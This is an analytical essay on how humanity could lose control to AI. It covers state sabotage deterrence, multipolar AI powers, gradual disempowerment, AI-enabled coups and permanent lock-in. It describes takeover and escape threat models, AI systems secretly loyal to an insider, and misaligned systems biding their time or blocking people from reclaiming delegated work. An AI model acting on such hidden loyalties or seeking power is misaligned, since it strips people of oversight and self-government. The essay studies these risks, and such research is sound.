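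Knowing when to strike may be even harder. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing a red line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Abecassis objects that progress towards this point is gradual, so a state could pass it without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to act. The last step to superintelligence might also take only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold adds that states can't easily see how far a rival has got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise considers the arrangement stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

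States could demand inspections and threaten to attack if a rival refused. Abecassis finds this circular, because states would need the inspections to know whether the rival had crossed the line that justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be effective even if nobody knows exactly where the line is. For example, no rival has destroyed the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said precisely how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a nationwide power cut would be obvious to everyone, while a rival might not notice that a data centre had begun to automate its own research.

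Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that states would see the danger early enough to consider measures as aggressive as sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. That may be true, but preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building an atomic bomb, even though for several years only the United States had such weapons.

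A credible threat could also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which stops its own project loses essentially what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. If success would be worth 100 to the state and sabotage works nine times out of ten, racing is worth 10 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the threat has to include a further penalty greater than 10 to deter the state.

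Hendrycks and Khoja say that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its defiance would reveal hostile intentions that could justify stronger measures against it. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up some of the idea's appeal. Abecassis distinguishes between making a project fail, which is relatively stable, and punishing a state for trying, which could lead to a wider war. If making the project fail isn't enough to deter a state, deterrence depends on punishment.

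Comparisons with nuclear weapons can overstate or understate how well deterrence works in an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates that a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only when the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the upfront cost, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 when π is one half, and 9,100 when π is one tenth. A country that can reliably strike back is therefore quite safe. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't strike back because the winner dominates it completely. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides are ruined. Holding back therefore offers neither side much protection. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two situations differ, but argue that MAIM doesn't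 need retaliation because it works by disrupting a project before it succeeds.

Some researchers would rather reduce the reasons to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a state could convince a rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, which would give the rival less reason to start a preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over an all-out race. If countries could withstand the arrival of a much better AI elsewhere, being first would be less decisive. This strategy resembles Carlsmith's advice to keep the world strong relative to any single AI, and the resilience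 would protect people against misaligned AI systems as well as hostile states.

Deterrence between states, which relies on their ability to sabotage one another's AI projects, offers hope mainly before an AI system escapes. A government that might lose its data centres can agree to stop its project to protect them. Once a system has escaped and spread across many countries, threatening to bomb its developer's computers gives nobody control over it. Stopping it would require many governments to act together.

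### Whether many AI powers leave people room to bargain

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper that people would probably be safer with many powerful AI systems than with one. Suppose each new AI system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will have some powerful advocates. Even if most of the systems are not aligned, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do in international politics.

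A small partner can matter when larger rivals are evenly matched. For example, two rival AI blocs might each hold 45 percent of the world's power, while human governments hold the remaining 10 percent. If it takes more than half to win a dispute, neither bloc can win alone, but either can win with the governments' help. The governments are then as useful an ally as the other bloc, despite having less than a quarter of its power. But if one bloc grows to 51 percent, or the two blocs make a deal, the governments' share no longer affects the outcome.

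The 10 percent example also depends on whether AI systems fail independently. If each of ten systems has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one is. But if developers all use the same flawed training method, the systems may well be all aligned or all misaligned, and the chance of having at least one aligned system would be only 10 percent. A single aligned system among ten might also be too weak to help.

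Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AI powers to a single one. The main weakness they acknowledge in this position is the risk of war. Powerful AI systems might fight for years, and people could die as bystanders even if some of the systems were trying to protect them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a one-time gamble on a single AI system might be safer if lasting conflict were likely enough.

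There also may not be many powers for long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI system that wants to disable its rivals before they can resist. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. A rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare will be ready after 18 days, so it survives an attack that takes 30 days. A rival that is 60 days behind can't stop an attack that takes 6 days. They show that someone who thinks the lag would probably be months, and attack and defence would take only days, could put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more.

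Those figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but the model is useful for comparing safeguards. Stronger defences and a smaller gap between leading developers would make it more likely that several powers survive, but would do little to stop the survivors from cooperating against people. To prevent that, people would need enough power to be worth having as allies, and some way to notice if the AI powers began making deals without them.

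### Whether people have lost when the AIs are divided

In the hypothetical case of divided AI systems, governments can still block the use of some ports and power stations but can no longer steer events. Together, the AI systems have enough power to decide what happens to humanity, so this is a takeover, even though no single system carried it out and the systems are still competing.

Losing control to competing AI systems need not be a final defeat, because the systems need energy and governments can withhold some of it. If a system would lose to its rivals without that energy, it has a reason to offer people something in return, such as protection or a share of the land. The governments' best plan might then considerably raise the chance of an acceptable future, so by the influence measure they would not have reached their point of no return.

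But they would have to use the plan, and the shutdown game applies here too. If governments refuse access separately, an AI system can make a deal with whichever one asks for least. If they all agree to refuse unless people get decent terms, their position is much better, but each has to trust the others not to make a private deal. Refusal also works only if the AI systems can't take the ports and power stations by force, as a bloc with no use for human allies might do.

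This position probably weakens over time. AI systems that compete for energy have strong reason to build power stations that people can't switch off. They might also be able to settle disputes with one another for less than they would have to give people in return for help. Governments would pass their point of no return when AI systems no longer needed anything governments could withhold, or when no AI system would make a separate deal with them. Until then, people would have a chance to bargain for an acceptable future, and good reason to do it early.

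## Losing control without any AI seizing it

In the case of drift, every AI system obeys its owner and every election is honest, but votes no longer change what happens. No AI system took power from the voters. To describe what they have lost, we need to define control in terms of what people can achieve, whether or not AI systems do as they are told.

### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. A lottery winner wasn't in control of winning, because nobody can rely on it. Which goals are attainable changes over time. For most of history no one could plausibly have aimed to send a person to the Moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century a government could.

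Control in this sense has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals, and to change them when they fail or stop making sense. A shop that is losing money might change what it stocks, or close its premises and sell online.
- They need a working control loop, which means that they sense what is going on, decide what to do, act, and then check the result. A thermostat does this when it measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off.
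- They need enough variety in their responses to cope with whatever happens. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails this requirement, and so does a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year.
- The people and machines they rely on must have goals that fit theirs well enough. A delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive, but it doesn't matter to the company if a driver also wants to learn the guitar.

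The requirement of variety comes from W. Ross Ashby's work in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Chin and colleagues add that what a system will do matters more than what it could do. For example, a powerful heater leaves a room cold in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power. The requirements can also conflict. A company that gives its drivers strict orders keeps their goals in line with its own, but leaves the drivers less able to cope with a closed road.

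The Titanic shows why Chin and colleagues distinguish levels of control. The ship could stay afloat with four compartments flooded, so if the iceberg had flooded only four, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but not of the ship. The iceberg flooded five, and the ship sank. Even then, Chin and colleagues point out, the passengers would probably have reached New York with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

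None of the four requirements involves an opponent, so people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. For example, AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, but courts still find it hard to check. If courts received enough of it, judges could no longer reliably establish what had happened, although no AI system would control the court. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, two booksellers on Amazon used automatic pricing programs that reacted to each other until they priced a single book at more than $23 million. Each program followed its owner's rule, but the resulting price made it impossible for either owner to sell the book.

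Chin and colleagues' definition of control can miss slow losses. They count people as in control if they set only plausible goals and have reliable ways to achieve them. People who had given up on influencing their government, and aimed only to keep a nice garden, would therefore be in control. But Chin and colleagues also define control of a particular goal, and that definition can detect slow losses if we choose the goal in advance. For example, we can ask whether people could still change the tax system if they wanted to, even if they have stopped wanting to.

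### Whether humanity meets the requirements

Chin and colleagues apply the same requirements to humanity as a whole, which has no central authority and never designed a control loop for itself. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue with, persuade and imitate one another. The table summarises their examples.

| Requirement | How humanity has met it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol, and the United Nations' development goals | People adopt the view that AI should succeed humanity |
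| A working loop | The ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer | Governments hand decisions about war to AI because they fear that rivals will |
| Variety | Many peoples and institutions, which fail for unrelated reasons | The same few AI models make the same mistakes everywhere |
| Aligned goals | Ideas compete through conversation, trade and the press | Software that maximises attention decides which ideas people see |

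The ozone layer is the best evidence that humanity can sometimes be in control of a goal. People noticed that the layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and enforced the ban well enough for the layer to start recovering. But humanity's control has always been partial. This was success on one problem, and it needed agreement among states that often fail to agree.

The threat to variety is easier to measure than the others. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of the language models that businesses rent for their own software. When one human clerk misjudges a case, another may well get a similar one right, but two offices using the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

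The evidence on alignment is harder to interpret. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change lasted after they switched it off. Newspapers and preachers have also changed people's opinions, without anyone concluding that humanity had lost control. A shift in opinion across billions of people that no one had chosen or argued for would be new.

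### How institutions could stop needing people

Chin and colleagues expect humanity as a whole to lose control gradually, through many small and often sensible decisions to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues explain in more detail how this could happen. They argue that two things keep institutions working for people. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions depend on human work and thought, so they run into trouble if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may be more important, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a world without it.

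In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy, and workers receive around 60 percent of the economy's income. Companies sell people what they want because people have money, which they get mainly by working for companies. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. AI might take over that part too, and it can work without rest and be copied for the cost of the computers it runs on.

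Competition would then put pressure on any company that kept people in charge. For example, suppose two companies start at the same size. One requires human approval for important decisions and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 8 percent. The company with human approval would have about 19 percent of their combined business after 30 years and less than 6 percent after 60, even though it grew every year and nobody took anything from it.

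Early signs could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Workers who judged the danger by their pay would see no reason to worry until late in the process.

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideologies needed living people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to die out. If AI systems came to write, recommend and pass on most ideas, an ideology could survive even if it was disastrous for people. A small and mostly harmless example already exists. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Newspapers and social media users wrote about Sydney, and AI companies trained later models on that writing. Models from other companies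 now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted productive workers and willing armies had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to consider that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. With AI, a government could fund itself by taxing automated companies and police its citizens with machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded mainly by oil revenue, whose rulers often depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

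### Why one institution might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could use the state to fix an economy that had stopped serving people, because the economy can also influence the state. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Automated companies could similarly use their wealth to oppose laws meant to restrain them.

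Some remedies would also move the problem elsewhere. If people lost their jobs, a government could tax automated companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state, while the state no longer depended on their taxes. If the government tried to protect culture by deciding what AI systems may say to people, it would gain power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct power would limit the government, but would also make it more exposed to any views AI systems had persuaded voters to hold.

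Such remedies may still work, depending on whether the institution responsible still answers to people when it acts. A parliament that voters can replace could set up a citizen-owned fund that later governments would find hard to take away, but it would have little reason to do so once it no longer needed its voters.

### Losing influence while getting richer

In relative disempowerment, people could lose most of their influence over the economy while getting richer. Suppose the economy now produces 100 units and people spend 70 of them, and some decades later it produces 10,000 and they spend 210. They are three times as rich, but their share has fallen from 70 percent to about 2 percent, and most companies could ignore what they want at almost no cost.

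The disempowerment could become absolute if automated companies bid up the prices of land and energy tenfold. Even with three times the money, the same people could then afford only 30 percent as much land and energy as before, though entertainment might still be cheap and plentiful.

The distinction applies to culture and the state too. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom have better means than ever to make and share traditional art but remain marginal in the countries where they live. In the absolute form, people could neither understand nor benefit from the culture around them. Under relative disempowerment, a state might have little crime and excellent services, and its politicians would formally make the decisions, but AI systems would draft the laws and advise on which ones to pass. In the absolute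 form, citizens would live under laws they couldn't understand, and the state might treat human decisions as a security risk.

The milder stage may decide the outcome, because by the time people were going hungry, they would have lost the economic and political influence they needed to do anything about it. People who wait for obvious suffering before acting may therefore act too late. Drift is an example of relative disempowerment, at least where the state is concerned.

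### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

Christiano made a related argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he described society "going out with a whimper". He expected machine learning to make people better at getting what they can measure, which isn't always what they want. For example, a school system might raise test scores every year while its pupils learned less. He thought human reasoning would gradually lose the ability to compete with manipulation that improves by trial and error, until people had no real ability to influence where society was going.

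Christiano wrote that in the short term this would look much like companies lobbying against the public interest. People could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. It would be hard to raise the alarm because every step would resemble a problem that society had survived before.

But a discussion of the essay titled *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* notes that Christiano's scenarios assume nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. His scenarios therefore involve more than obedient tools and careless owners. Another commenter argued that the AI systems would end up with military force that people couldn't overcome even if they united. A gradual loss of control could therefore end in something close to a seizure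 of power.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. He imagined a workforce equivalent to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop them if they tried to take it back. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems that would by then be the majority, would oppose going back.

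Andrew Critch, who studies the risks from many interacting AI systems, puts more weight on competition between companies. Kulveit and colleagues quote a "production web" scenario that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, companies automate and prefer to trade with other automated companies because both let them act faster. Eventually the automated companies supply one another with everything they need, so they have no commercial reason to protect people. Critch calls such outcomes multipolar failures, because many actors cause them together and none is in charge. In 2024, he gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that led to its extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. This estimate is one researcher's guess, and it concerns extinction, which is far worse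 than drift.

Christiano replied to Critch in an online discussion that the problem in stories like the production web would basically be resolved if each AI system were well aligned with the person it worked for. In Critch's story, shareholders can no longer collect the profits of companies they nominally own, which suggests that the AI systems running those companies were not serving them. Christiano thought people in the story must have accepted less reliable systems because those systems were more capable, so progress on alignment would give people a better choice. He also expected reasonably aligned AI systems to coordinate much as people do.

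Critch answered that companies would use AI as soon as it was reliable enough to give them an advantage, even if it was not yet reliable enough to preserve human existence. He saw the underlying problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which takes both cooperation and technical progress to solve.

Drift is a useful test of this disagreement because every system in that case already obeys its owner. Imagine ten owners who each gain 5 by letting an AI system act without human approval. Each time one of them does this, every owner loses 1 because the economy becomes harder for people to influence. An owner who does it alone gains 4 overall, but if all ten do it, each loses 5 overall, even though every system does what its owner asked.

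A good AI adviser could help, however, by warning the owners and negotiating an agreement between them. So Christiano is right that aligned AI would make the problem much easier to solve. But the owners would still have to ask for that advice and follow it, and competition might leave them little time.

### How well the argument holds up

The case for gradual disempowerment depends on several claims:

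- Institutions serve people largely because they need people.
- AI will be able to replace people in nearly every role that gives them influence.
- Competition will push institutions to replace them.
- Votes and property won't be enough to protect people once institutions no longer need them.
- Nobody will stop or reverse the process in time.

The comparison with oil states only partly supports the first claim. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state can stay responsive even when it has another source of income. States also look after pensioners who no longer work. But neither example shows what a state would do if it needed hardly anybody, because Norway's officials, police and voters are all people, and most of them expect to be pensioners one day.

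*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who thinks many smaller harms from AI could build up until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. It points out that gradual scenarios commonly assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This criticism is fair, because mass unemployment might bring to power a government that stopped AI development, and a war might destroy the factories and data centres that development relied on. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a country that held back might fall behind one that didn't, but that shows only that stopping would be difficult.

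#### Could AI advise and represent people?

AI systems loyal to the people they serve could explain complicated laws to them, notice when a policy was hurting them, and negotiate on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such AI delegates, but they also say that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough.

Both points seem right. A brilliant lawyer can explain the law and get the best available deal, but can't do much for a client with nothing to offer and no court to appeal to. AI delegates would help most if people had them while companies and governments still needed human labour and consent. This objection weakens the claim that nobody would stop the process in time, but not the claim about dependence. If loyal AI delegates arrived early enough, gradual disempowerment would be considerably less likely.

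#### Don't owners and voters still have the power?

Someone might also object that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so AI systems would have only as much power as people let them use. This is literally true in the case of drift, where an owner can order an AI system to do something unprofitable and it will obey.

But owners who give such orders would gradually fall behind those who let AI decide, as in the example of the two companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs as the economy grew around them, even though they kept much of their land.

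Voters are in a stronger position, because a law can bind every company at once. If a law required human approval everywhere, companies would no longer gain an advantage by doing without it, at least within one country. Formal power is therefore very useful as long as courts and officials carry out what voters decide, which is a good reason to use it early. But owning shares and having a vote don't by themselves show that people are in control.

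### Whether humanity was ever in control

Some critics argue that people can't lose control because they never had it. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for this argument. They also discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who call control a "fantasy" and hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. Kulveit and colleagues report a similar concern from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks culture could drift in ways that do catastrophic harm because the pressures that once favoured beneficial customs have weakened. If culture already changes in ways that nobody chose, AI would be only the latest cause of such changes.

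*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the EA Forum, observes that people are good at small and medium-sized projects, such as constructing buildings and running vaccination campaigns, but mostly don't control what happens on the largest scale. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons and social media, hardly seems like what people in the 1870s hoped for. Market forces, arms races and the spread of ideas produce results that no one planned. For example, millions of individual decisions to buy meat created factory farming, which many people find repugnant.

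But the objection shows only that control was never complete. According to the same essay, people understand too little, care too little about the distant future, and find it hard to cooperate, but these are all matters of degree. People eradicated smallpox, abolished slavery in law and put astronauts on the Moon because they set out to. Partial control is still useful, as a rudder is to a sailor who can't control the wind. Chin and colleagues make a similar reply to Watson and Brezovec, who would rather understand how a system works and shape its conditions, which is roughly what Chin and colleagues mean by control.

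Besides the ability to steer, people have had a less obvious protection, a limit on how badly things could go. Nobody planned the price of bread in a medieval town, but rulers who let people starve eventually ran short of workers and soldiers. This protection was slow and often cruel, but it worked even when people controlled very little. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could remove it. Someone who thinks humanity never steered should still take this seriously, because on that view the limit provided most of people's protection.

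*On the emergence of history's reins* notes that a company today can still succeed while serving the values of its owners and employees, partly because its competitors are also far from perfectly efficient. AI could improve people's foresight and help them cooperate, so they might guide the future better than they ever have. But it could also make competition so intense that a company with any purpose besides winning would fail. The critics are right that people would then be losing only partial control, but people would also be losing the chance to improve it.

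### What surviving institutions would prove

In the case of drift, officials can count votes correctly, a parliament can meet regularly and a court can publish judgments even if none of this affects what happens. These activities therefore don't prove that the institutions still have influence.

Surviving institutions are still valuable because people could use them to legally order that decisions be taken back from AI systems, without starting a revolution, and citizens would already be used to obeying the institutions' orders. But an institution is useful for recovery only if some order it gave would take effect, which people can check.

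Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of laws. These would give a useful warning, but they show how much people have delegated rather than how much influence they have lost. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd with a dog, who doesn't direct each sheep but still gets the flock to go where he wants.

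A better measure would compare what happens when people want something with what happens when they don't:

responsiveness = P(change happens, if people want it) − P(change happens, if they don't)

If governments make a change 60 percent of the time when most people want it and 30 percent of the time when most people oppose it, responsiveness is 30 percentage points. If the figures are 45 and 44 percent, responsiveness is 1 point, even if the government runs well. Polls and records of legislation could provide a rough estimate, but it would be too high if AI systems persuaded people to want whatever was already going to happen.

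An experiment could deal with that problem. A panel of citizens, deliberating without AI advice, would list 100 changes it wanted to see in decisions that AI systems now handle. A lottery would choose 50 of these, and the government would order them through its normal channels. Two years later, human inspectors would check how many of the 100 had happened. If 40 of the 50 ordered changes and 10 of the other 50 had happened, the orders would have made a difference of 60 percentage points. If only 12 of the ordered changes and 10 of the others had happened, the difference would be 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

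The list would need to include some changes that cost automated companies money, because orders to move a bus stop might still succeed long after orders to tax data centres had stopped working. The experiment should also start before anyone suspects a problem. Democracies have never been perfectly responsive, so a low score means little without an earlier one to compare it with. A court that blocks a popular but unconstitutional law isn't a sign of lost control, as long as people could change the constitution.

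Whose orders fail also matters. If ministers could still get what they wanted but citizens couldn't, a few people would still have control. In a true case of drift, the ministers' orders would fail too.

A government that was losing influence might refuse to run the test, and institutions might respond to the panel's orders only because they knew inspectors were coming. A single bad result would show that ordinary orders no longer work, but a larger effort might still succeed.

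### Whether drift is a defeat

Votes could stop mattering even if every AI system obeys its owner because, as with the two booksellers, nobody controls the combined result. For example, a minister could order a system to raise pensions, and it would. The finance ministry's system, which has standing instructions to balance the budget, would then cut care for the elderly by the same amount, and companies' systems would respond to the extra spending by raising prices. Pensioners would be no better off, even though every system had followed its instructions.

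By Chin and colleagues' definition, the people in this case have lost control of where their society is going. They can still choose goals and vote for them, but their decisions no longer have the intended effect. This is not an AI takeover, because no AI system gained power against anyone's will. Carlsmith's definition of loss of control would probably exclude it too, since he doesn't count power that people hand over voluntarily. But people agreed only to each separate decision to delegate, not to the combined result.

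Even so, drift as described is not yet a final defeat. Since every system does what its owner says, the owners could recover control by agreeing to give compatible orders. The ministries could agree on a budget, for example, and require their systems to let elected officials overrule them. This might be expensive and politically difficult, but no AI system would resist. In the terms of the previous section, a coalition of people could secure the outcome, although it is not clear that they would work out what to do or be willing to do it.

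Drift would become final if this joint effort could no longer work. The AI systems might stop obeying, perhaps because someone had put them in charge of deciding which orders were valid. People might forget how to run essential services, so that taking back control would cause a famine. They might also pass Alfour's soft point of no return and become unable to want control back. Any of these could happen gradually, and honest elections could still take place afterward. Voters who find that their orders have stopped working should therefore try a joint recovery while the systems still obey, even if life is comfortable.

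## When a few people keep control and everyone else loses it

In a human seizure of power, one leader's orders always take effect and nobody else can refuse them, whereas under drift even a minister's orders have no more effect than a citizen's vote. Definitions that require AI systems to be outside "anyone's" control exclude the seizure, because the leader controls all the systems. Whether the seizure is a final defeat depends on how a leader could gain such control and how long it could last.

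### How AI could help a small group seize power

Rulers have always needed other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to carry them out. Afterwards he needs clerks, police and engineers to keep the country running. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6 percent. With five people, it is 77 percent. Real plotters choose people they trust, so their odds would be better, but a smaller plot would still be less likely to be exposed.

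Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which advanced AI could make most of those people unnecessary.

- **Openly loyal AI workers.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person rather than the law. Unlike the people they replaced, these systems would not refuse an order. The change need not look like a plot, since automating an army might save money and lives.
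- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company could train systems that seem to serve their customers but secretly serve that person. An army might test the systems, find nothing wrong and install them everywhere. If AI systems also helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The plotter would need no authority over the army, because its generals would believe that they were in command until the day of the coup.
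- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or a government could keep the strongest systems to themselves. They would then have the work of a vast number of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while their opponents had to make do with weaker systems. An ordinary conspiracy can't hire 10,000 experts without someone talking.

All three remove the dependence on human work that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, helps keep institutions serving people. Here somebody removes it on purpose, perhaps within a few years, whereas in gradual disempowerment it disappears without anyone intending it.

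A leader who did this would risk losing power to the AI systems. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* noted that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment works, since the systems would have taken over a country and handed power straight back to the person who gave the orders. But the plotter would have to trust the systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to keep them in check at the same time. The attempt would therefore make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The invented case of human seizure assumes that the systems are obedient, but a real leader might be unable to tell obedient systems from ones waiting for a better moment.

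### What lock-in means

People who seize power may later lose it. Lock-in happens when an arrangement of power or values becomes so stable that it lasts indefinitely, but writers disagree about how to define it precisely. *What is lock-in* collects several definitions. Under one, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a single AI decision-maker with unchanging values at the top of the world order.

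In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) For example, someone might now think there is a 50 percent chance that people in a thousand years will be able to remove their rulers. If a coup reduced that chance to 2 percent, it would have locked the matter in, even if daily life went on as before.

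The philosopher William MacAskill prefers this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape, because that would exclude rulers who could change course at any time but never will, and he regards them as some of the central cases. His definition doesn't sharply separate lock-in from other lasting influence, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. It also allows lock-in to be good, as a permanent end to slavery would be.

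### Why regimes have ended, and whether a future one would

Many regimes have ended when their ruler died. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and the country held free elections less than two years later. MacAskill points out that digital minds don't age and that AI might find ways to stop people ageing too. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

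A ruler who did die could leave behind an AI system to enforce a constitution. In MacAskill's account, which follows *AGI and Lock-in*, the ruler trains the system to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it, then gives it power over the police and the army. Copies of its weights are stored in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. As the working versions learn and change, someone regularly reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the U.S. Constitution.

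But the original could not prevent every kind of drift. It would have to judge situations that its makers never thought of, such as whether a thousand copies of one mind get a thousand votes. Learning enough to judge them well might change its values, but without that learning it might enforce the old rules in ways that nobody, including the dead ruler, would have wanted. Stalin's copies might also quarrel, since each could believe that Stalin should rule and that it should be the copy in charge.

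Revolts succeed when people stop obeying. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days once the army changed sides. An army of obedient machines would not change sides, and MacAskill thinks a future ruler might not even face discontent. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose their preferences. Parents or governments might one day choose the preferences of human children too. If subjects were designed to approve of their ruler, the ruler would not need secret police to control them.

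MacAskill thinks a similar danger could arise without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its successors to share its views could preserve its mistakes forever, even if it meant well.

Rulers could still fight one another. If five generals each commanded a fifth of the robots, their subjects' obedience would not settle a dispute between the generals. A single leader avoids this problem only until someone has to succeed that leader.

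Foreign powers have also brought regimes down, as Vietnam did when it drove Pol Pot from power in 1979. A world government would have no foreign rivals to remove it. MacAskill adds that a divided world could be just as stable if defence became permanently much easier than attack, since nobody could conquer anybody else. He thinks settling space might have this effect. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely.

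Rival states might sabotage a project before it gave anyone control of the world, so a world government may never form. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's paper, also doubted that a divided world would become stable. The reader argued that undying institutions with conflicting values would compete, and natural selection would continue as it has for life on Earth. This seems right unless defence is much easier than attack. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them. He thinks advanced technology could make the defenders' advantage permanent, but nobody has seen such technology yet.

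Economic and technological change, the last of these causes, creates newly powerful groups and leaves old ones behind. MacAskill argues that this change would stop at "technological maturity", when society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. Rulers with superintelligent advisers would also make fewer mistakes. But a regime would first have to survive what he expects to be the fastest technological change in history, when an unexpected weapon or idea would be most likely to bring it down.

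### From ten years to forever

A regime would not need all of these protections on its first day. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether control by a few people becomes permanent depends on how quickly the regime's risk of falling shrinks. Suppose the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each of a series of periods, where the first lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. It then has a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which last 10,230 years in total, but it is practically certain to fall eventually. If the chance of falling instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never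 falling. The two regimes would look identical for the first ten years.

The point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders might have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds the founders' liberal values into institutions that AI enforces.

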